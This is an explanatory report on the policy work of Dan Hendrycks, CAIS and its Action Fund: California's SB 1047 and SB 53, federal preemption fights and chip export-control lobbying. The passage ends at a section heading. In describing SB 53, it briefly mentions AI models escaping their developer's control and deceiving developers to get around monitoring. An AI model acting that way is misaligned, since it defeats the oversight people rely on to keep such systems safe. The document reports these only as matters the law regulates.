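# Dan Hendrycks and the CAIS Action Fund: policy advocacy after the veto of SB 1047

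## What did SB 1047 and SB 53 require, and where did Hendrycks's organisations stand?

Dan Hendrycks is an AI researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on the large-scale dangers of AI. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement in 2023, in which several hundred experts, including the heads of major AI companies, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024 its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill it had helped to draft. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take safety measures, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which requires those developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. If the lobbying arm had a part in SB 53, there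 is almost no public record of it.

### A charity and its lobbying arm

CAIS is a charity, and US tax law limits how much charities can lobby, so a second organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund), does the political work. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without those limits but whose donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. The Fund works from Washington and describes itself as nonpartisan. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the country from AI-related threats to national security. Its executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former Capitol Hill chief of staff. The Fund's *Action Fund Team* says he had a key role in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip manufacturing.

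The Fund was set up partly because of SB 1047. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024) quotes the Fund's senior policy counsel as saying that after Scott Wiener, the San Francisco Democrat who wrote the bill, contacted CAIS, "we wanted to have a vehicle that could do more direct policy work."

The charity publishes a newsletter that explains policy to general readers, while the Fund endorses legislation and lobbies for it. Hendrycks also speaks in his own name. A statement from one of the three does not commit the others, so the split matters when working out where "CAIS" stands on a bill.

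### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, if their training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises what SB 1047 would have required. Before training, developers would have needed cybersecurity protections, reasonable measures against critical harm and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set the auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Operators of large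 computing clusters would have had to evaluate whether a customer meant to train a covered model on their machines.

Under SB 1047, a developer whose model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have been fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. At the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders.

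In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that helps draft it and campaigns for it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* names three sponsors: the Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action presented the bill as a check on the unaccountable power of Big Tech. The Fund instead stressed the bill's moderation. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, its senior policy counsel, called the bill "light-touch, common-sense legislation" and described the changes Wiener had made after talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. A June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included a similar argument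 that the bill created no licensing regime and no ban on large models, and that a basic risk assessment was the least Californians should expect.

Much of the technology industry opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) named the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li among those who warned that it would stifle innovation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued in a coalition letter to the Assembly that the country needed one national approach because separate state laws would fragment the rules. CCIA (2024) also cited draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute as evidence that the federal government was already acting, and quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed."

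Gorrell's July 19 article in Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup whose tools seemed well placed to supply the audit data that SB 1047 would demand. The concern about a conflict of interest had some basis, since the bill required developers to hire auditors and a larger market for testing tools could have benefited the company. Gray Swan replied that it was not an auditing company, would not become one, and had a business model independent of the bill. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid the appearance of a conflict and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. Fortune reported that he announced the same on X. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the sponsors' side, valued the equity at about $20 million.

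The legislature passed SB 1047 anyway, and Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He thought regulation had to be based on empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. But he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

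*California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a September 2025 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, attributed the veto to pressure from national Democratic leadership and industry lobbying. Pelosi's public criticism shows that there was pressure. It is harder to establish how much that pressure influenced Newsom compared with his stated reasons, and the newsletter offered no evidence of this.

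### From the working group to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, described their final report of June 17, 2025 as a "trust, but verify" framework. The group did not endorse a particular bill, but it recommended that developers report serious incidents and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that whistleblowers have stronger protection. It also saw a role for independent evaluation.

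Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and in July he amended it to follow the report. On July 16 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits to check whether each developer was following its own safety protocol. The audits would start in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to develop. The amendments of September 5 removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July version would have made public developers' assessments of the risks from using models internally, but the amendments replaced these with confidential summaries for the state. The committee's September analysis described these changes as a response to the bill's opponents.

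The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). CAIS's newsletter wrongly gave the date of passage as September 17. The table compares the Assembly committee's description of SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

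| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall only on companies with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Adopt safeguards and a shutdown capability; withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
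| Audits | Compulsory, by an outside auditor | None; large developers disclose how far they involved outside evaluators |
| Liability | Penalties when a model causes harm or an imminent risk to public safety | No new liability for harm; penalties for failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

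SB 53 is a disclosure law, whereas SB 1047 would have put conditions on training and release. Its central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses and how it protects its model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

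The developer must report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Even if nobody is hurt, it must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks may take concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and the developer may not retaliate.

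Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so. Even for the smallest company the clause covers, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, although one company could commit several violations.

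### Where CAIS and the Fund stood on SB 53

The Fund did not sponsor SB 53. Two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047, and the third was the Secure AI Project. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists nearly fifty supporters, including other AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but not CAIS or the Fund. (It does list the Center for AI Policy, which is a separate organisation.) Both are also absent from the Assembly committee's lists in July and September, from the letter that Encode (2025) and its allies sent to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 7, and from the letter that Encode (2025) and a group of mostly child-safety and youth organisations sent to Newsom on September 24.

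On that same September day, while SB 53 awaited the governor's decision, the Fund published a piece about a federal chip-security bill. The Fund listed six posts between March 2025 and March 2026, none with SB 53 in its title. Some of the expertise behind SB 1047 evidently moved to SB 53 with Nathan Calvin, who had written for the Fund on the first bill and signed the August 2025 letter on behalf of Encode. His signature did not commit the Fund, his former employer.

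CAIS wrote about SB 53 in its newsletter, calling the bill "the Legislature's weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The rest of the piece mostly explains the bill, though the staff showed sympathy for its aims, writing that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and need warning of incidents before they escalate. They thought Newsom was more likely to sign this time because SB 53 required only transparency and drew on his own working group. They did not ask readers to support the bill or urge Newsom to sign it. Their summary slightly overstates the law's scope by applying the safety framework requirement to frontier developers in general, when the statute applies it only to large ones.

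The Assembly committee quoted Hendrycks's textbook on how persuasive AI systems could erode people's shared sense of reality, but the passage did not address the merits of SB 53. No statement by him for or against the bill appears in the committee analyses, the coalition letters, the newsletter or the Fund's list of posts, so his position, like the Fund's, is unknown. The absence of a signature is weak evidence either way, because allied groups often divide work and an organisation can favour a bill without registering support.

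### The arguments over SB 53

Supporters presented SB 53 as a modest first step. In its August letter, Encode argued that the bill demanded little compared with what large developers already did voluntarily, and that it would not burden smaller companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a letter quoted by the Assembly committee that without a legal minimum, laboratories with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. The September letter to Newsom argued that whistleblower protections like those in SB 53 could have allowed social media whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen to warn policymakers years earlier.

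Critics who wanted stronger rules doubted that SB 53 would constrain companies much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without compulsory outside verification, the state is likely to catch only fairly egregious violations. It also argues that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must contain, so a company could publish one that requires it to do almost nothing, or drop an inconvenient commitment by issuing a new version.

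The statute largely supports this. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it need not use any. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill prescribed no particular standards. A developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance. These rules expose a developer that weakens its framework to public criticism, but they don't prevent it from doing so. Enforcement capacity is another concern. The state Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for an earlier version, under which it would also have received the incident reports, and said it could not absorb the cost without new funding.

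New York's RAISE Act was stricter. The version awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in September 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, jointly opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that the law should be based on the risk a model poses, not the size of its developer, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a highly capable model. They could also cite the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on developers' characteristics. The argument has some merit, but it implies that the law should cover more companies, which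 is hard to reconcile with the groups' complaints about the burden of compliance.

CCIA had opposed SB 1047 partly on the grounds that such rules belong at the national level. Anthropic (2025) also preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but endorsed SB 53 because "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington." Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, and the act does not apply where federal law overrides it. The drafters could not settle whether Congress would replace state rules with federal ones or block them without a replacement, as the moratorium proposed earlier in 2025 would have done.

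### The law in force

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states, and it made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, on December 19, before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025), which cites the 2026 code, still caps penalties at $1 million.

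Starting on January 1, 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General to do the same for whistleblower reports. The individual reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so in December 2026 outsiders still have little way of knowing how many incidents developers have disclosed.

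## What did they say about federal attempts to block state AI laws?

In May 2025, less than four months before California passed SB 53, the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This proposal became known as the moratorium, and it was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A CAIS adviser criticised the moratorium to a reporter, and CAIS's commentary site ran an article against it. Neither Hendrycks nor the Fund appears to have taken a public position on it or on later federal attempts to block state AI laws.

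### How the moratorium changed and failed

The moratorium was section 43201(c) of President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It covered state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It left a House committee on May 14, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), and the full House passed the bill on May 22. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Budget bills of this kind need only a simple majority, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps policy provisions out of them.

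To get round the rule, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the ban so that states that regulated AI would lose funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal programme to extend broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, who advises on the chamber's rules, then ruled that this condition could apply only to $500 million of new broadband money in the bill. That was about 1 percent of the earlier sum, or roughly $9 million for each of the 56 participating states and territories if divided evenly. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #58*, which reported the ruling and the vote, suggested that states might have given up the money and kept regulating. That seems likely for a state the size of California.

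Supporters kept amending the text. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that they renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and exempted "generally applicable" laws. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had criticised the original version, prepared a compromise that cut the term to five years and exempted state laws on internet protections. Blackburn dropped the compromise on July 1, after Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and others reportedly contacted her. She joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Cruz no longer had the votes and supported the amendment himself, so far fewer senators had opposed the idea than the 99–1 result suggests.

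### What people around CAIS said

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who advises CAIS on law and policy, partly agreed with the moratorium's supporters. After the vote, he told S&P Global (2025) that state regulation was not "some unalloyed good" and that it would be "better to have one set of laws instead of 50 sets of laws." He objected that the moratorium did not offer one good set of laws. S&P Global mentioned his CAIS role and his academic posts but did not present his view as CAIS's.

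O'Donoghue (2025) made a longer version of the argument in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, published on June 25 on the commentary site AI Frontiers. O'Donoghue called the proposal "a prohibition, not preemption", because Congress would remove almost all state AI rules without replacing them with a federal standard. Even the tobacco industry, when it sought preemption in 1965, accepted that it would need some federal law, in the form of warning labels. Supporters pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred state and local taxes on internet transactions for three years. O'Donoghue replied that the act dealt with one narrow tax question, whereas the moratorium covered a whole sector. O'Donoghue was a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, not a member of CAIS's staff, and AI Frontiers invites replies from people who disagree.

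The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* calls the measure "express" preemption because its text explicitly barred states from enforcing certain laws. R Street, a free-market think tank, is probably right about the legal term, and the 1998 act suggests that Congress can block state rules without writing its own. But O'Donoghue's policy objection holds whatever the measure is called. A history of preemption by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), O'Donoghue's own institution, found that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area and that differences between state laws are not usually enough to justify preemption.

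CAIS's newsletter explained the Senate fight without taking a side and linked to O'Donoghue's article. Its 2025 issues have no personal byline, so they can be attributed to CAIS but not to Hendrycks.

Neither CAIS nor the Fund is among the twenty opponents quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* and its sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, although Encode, the Fund's old ally on SB 1047, is quoted. CAIS is also not listed among the signatories of a coalition letter on the committee's website, and the Fund's news page has nothing on the moratorium. As with SB 53, this is weak evidence of inaction, since the Fund could have lobbied senators without announcing it.

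### The case for the moratorium

Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws would make companies put effort into compliance instead of innovation, and that the United States would fall behind China. O'Donoghue partly agreed. Colorado and Utah, for example, required different disclosures, so a company needed a separate process for each, and the relative cost was much higher for a startup than for a large firm. But O'Donoghue knew of no clear case in which a company could not obey two states' AI laws at once, and New York's legislators had limited their proposal to the largest frontier models. Since most of SB 53's duties also apply only to large companies, the burden on startups is a weak reason to block similar laws. It is a better argument against state rules on AI in hiring or housing, which can apply to small firms.

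O'Donoghue answered the argument about China by saying that thoughtful regulation builds public trust, which speeds up adoption. According to the article, a state could pass a law that endangered American competitiveness, but none had. The article included no measure of either effect, so this part of the dispute is largely a matter of judgement.

*A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argues that states harm interstate commerce by singling out AI when they could enforce the laws they already have. It points out that the moratorium exempted generally applicable laws. That exemption answers much of the warning from the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, that the moratorium would block lawsuits over fraud, wrongful death and medical misdiagnosis. It would not have protected laws written specifically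 for AI, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which bars the unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness in AI-generated content. General laws also can't replace SB 53, since a fraud statute cannot make a developer publish its safety framework.

### Who defeated it?

Besides Cruz, the moratorium's backers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Marc Andreessen, who had also opposed SB 1047. O'Donoghue wrote that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google were lobbying for the laxest possible rules, although big technology companies had not asked for a moratorium in their public submissions on the White House's AI Action Plan. Vice President J.D. Vance argued for preemption because it would stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025).

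The opposition was unusually broad. It included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the Teamsters union and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri promised to do everything he could to kill the measure. Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene and Thomas Massie also came out against it, which would have made a second House vote difficult.

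Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, celebrated its own lobbying after the vote. Schneier on Security credited Blackburn, whose part is the easiest to trace because the compromise collapsed when she left it. She had a local reason to leave, since her state's ELVIS Act was at risk. By then, MacDonough's ruling had removed most of the financial threat. Pressure from Republican governors and from Bannon probably influenced Republican senators more than letters from civil society groups did. No single organisation can show that it changed the result, and there is no evidence that CAIS or the Fund did.

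The coalition had not agreed on an acceptable alternative to the moratorium. Salib, Amodei and the Heritage Foundation complained that it came with no federal rules. Carson, ARI's president, said that "freezing state AI laws without a serious replacement is a political nonstarter." Other opponents rejected preemption itself. Demand Progress' *Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025), a coalition letter to the Senate, said that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable." In a later letter to the White House, Demand Progress and its allies asked for federal protections and for states to keep their power to go further.

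### The defence bill and the executive order

The next attempt came within five months. According to Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), reports emerged on November 17, 2025, that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Trump called for "one Federal Standard" the next day. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that attorneys general wrote to oppose the plan and that more than 270 state lawmakers also opposed it.

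The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* cited a poll in which 57 percent of voters opposed putting preemption in the defence bill and 19 percent supported it. The Institute for Family Studies, which ran the poll with YouGov, had campaigned against the moratorium. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise confirmed in December that the bill would not include the provision.

Trump then acted without Congress. The executive order he signed on December 11 gave several agencies separate tasks, which Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, sets out:

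- The Attorney General was to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and tie some broadband money to each state's rules.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
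- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs.
- The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was to help draft a national law, which could not propose to preempt state laws on child safety, among other subjects.

At the signing, Sacks said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had passed more than 100. The second figure better measures the patchwork of state laws, since companies do not have to comply with bills that have not passed. In a statement MacKenzie published in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, Carson predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts".

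The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* covered the order under the heading "Executive Order Blocks State AI Laws", but correctly explained that the president could not override state laws by himself. The staff called 2025 "a year of high effort and low yield" for the states, in which ambitious bills used up political capital but ended in vetoes or diluted laws, while the public battles hardened opposition in industry and the White House. They were criticising the state campaigns, not defending preemption. This may help explain why the Fund concentrated on federal chip policy, though that is a guess.

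The assessment was also somewhat too pessimistic. SB 53 was already law, and although the newsletter had warned that New York's governor might veto the RAISE Act, that did not happen. By June 2026, California, New York and Illinois all had frontier safety laws.

### Preemption with a replacement

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. Its central claim, quoted in the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), was that states should not regulate AI development, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. According to the law firm Proskauer, the administration wanted Congress to enact it by the end of the year.

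Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that offered much of what the moratorium had lacked. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks much like those in SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal rules.

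Carson still opposed it. He called preemption a "generational mistake" and said that the bill would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In 2025 he had complained about the lack of a replacement, but this draft contained one, so either he thought it inadequate or he had broader objections than he had stated. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, applied a clearer test, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Salib's argument is similar, since he wanted good laws as well as uniform ones. Another 203 state legislators from 42 states objected, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

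Some people who worry about AI risk have considered accepting preemption in exchange for federal safety rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues against such a deal on the grounds that each exemption Democrats demanded would lose Republican votes, and that safety groups would lose the trust of the wider coalition that had helped them. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, which had three sponsors from each party, is some evidence against the prediction about Republican votes.

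Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Congress had still not passed a preemption law by the end of November. In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Federal pressure may therefore have influenced Colorado without a federal statute or a court victory, although the timing alone does not prove it.

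Obernolte and Trahan's current bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal one. This would meet Salib's demand for a federal standard and much of Demand Progress's demand for state powers, but it would not give industry the single set of rules it wants. Someone would also have to decide which state laws were more protective.

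Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. In *AISN #85*, an issue of CAIS's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) called the midterm elections a success for advocates of AI regulation, but said it was unclear how strongly AI had influenced the congressional results. Hendrycks has co-signed every issue of the newsletter since at least June 2026.

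## What has the CAIS Action Fund lobbied for in Washington?

In Washington, the Fund has lobbied mainly for control over AI chips, the specialised processors needed in large numbers to train and run advanced models. It endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exporters check that these chips stay where the US government has authorised them to be. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law. Much of the Fund's agenda comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Hendrycks published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

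### The strategy and its deterrence proposal

The paper proposes that governments prepare for superintelligence through deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls its deterrence proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to stop the project. They could spy on it, then launch covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A government that expects this has less to gain from racing ahead. The paper therefore opposes an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because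 China would notice it and might sabotage it.

MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds, which is harder than retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence threatens to do. A rival has to detect the project, judge how close it is to a dangerous threshold, and do enough damage to delay it. A developer can copy a model's weights to another site, and satellites cannot detect a better training algorithm. A mistaken judgement could also start a war. An uncertain threat of sabotage may still discourage a government, but it is much less dependable than the comparison with nuclear deterrence suggests.

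Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness includes making more chips in the United States, which depends heavily on factories in Taiwan.

### From the strategy to the AI Action Plan

In March 2025 the Fund used the same three headings in its response to the Trump administration's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* summarises the proposals. The White House published the Plan that July, and several of the Fund's ideas appear in it, some in a weaker form.

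| The Fund's recommendation | The published Plan |
|---|---|
| Enforce export controls on chips more strongly | Included |
| Make location verification compulsory for advanced chips | Agencies should explore it |
| Consider turning the AI Safety Institute towards export enforcement | The institute, under a new name, evaluates AI models |
| Collect more intelligence on foreign frontier AI | Included |
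| Develop offensive cyber capabilities to deter dangerous AI projects abroad | Absent |
| Strengthen reporting requirements for frontier developers | Absent |
| Speed up domestic chip production | Included |
| Make immigration easier for top AI talent | Absent |
| Secure supply chains for drones and robots | Government and industry should identify the problems |

The overlap is weak evidence of influence. The White House received thousands of submissions, and many groups wanted stricter export enforcement or more American chip factories. Location verification was a more distinctive request, but Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had already proposed it in the Chip Security Act in May, two months before the Plan came out.

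The Fund also changed the deterrence proposal. In the paper, deterrence is mutual, so an American bid for dominance would also invite sabotage. The Fund's summary describes only the United States and its allies deterring their competitors. That version is easier to promote in Washington, but it omits the restraint on the United States that was supposed to make the arrangement stable.

### Other priorities and the lobbying budget

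The Fund's *Action Fund Policy Priorities* supports federal money and faster permits for chip factories, a registry of cutting-edge chips, and a public-private foundation to help the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. It also supports "know-your-customer" reporting by companies that provide advanced models, and protection for whistleblowers who disclose AI-related security threats. Protecting whistleblowers was also an aim of SB 53.

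The Fund has also joined the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP), an initiative by Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, to make American science ten times faster by 2030. In *Joining the ASAP Coalition*, the Fund said it would support "bold, responsible investments" in AI, computing and scientific infrastructure while safeguarding national security. Membership fits the competitiveness part of the strategy and distinguishes the Fund from safety groups that mainly want to slow AI development.

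The Fund's lobbying budget is small. It spent about $490,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025, according to provisional totals from an aggregator rather than directly from the Fund's federal filings. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against one of Banks's bills the year before. If both figures are right, Nvidia spent about twelve times as much against that bill as the Fund spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025.

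### The smuggling problem

US export controls bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them through companies in other countries and ship them on. The Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* estimates that 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024. The 140,000 figure is the median estimate from a June 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which gave a range from about 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Fund quotes only the median, which makes the scale of smuggling look better known than it is.

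There is much less doubt that smuggling happens. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, called it "just a fact", and the Fund says more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in three months of 2025. Huang had claimed there was "no evidence" of diversion, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

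The Fund argues that these chips matter because China cannot yet replace them. By its figures, the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15 percent. Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand for one Nvidia model, the H20, was an estimated 1.8 million. To show that the Chinese military uses American chips, the Fund cites a US company that paid $140 million after its chip software helped to power simulations of hypersonic missiles. This evidence is less relevant because tracking the location of chips would not have stopped a sale of software.

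### What the Chip Security Act requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

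Commerce would choose among several mechanisms, including software that checks a chip's location and periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. The Fund adds that a US-headquartered company, or its subsidiary, could certify that it still has secure control of the chips. Companies would hold the data and have to notify the government if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Fund often describes the bill as requiring location verification, which is true only in a broad sense, since Commerce could accept audits alone.

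The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. This protects companies from impossible demands but lets a reluctant Commerce Department require very little.

### How ping-based location verification works

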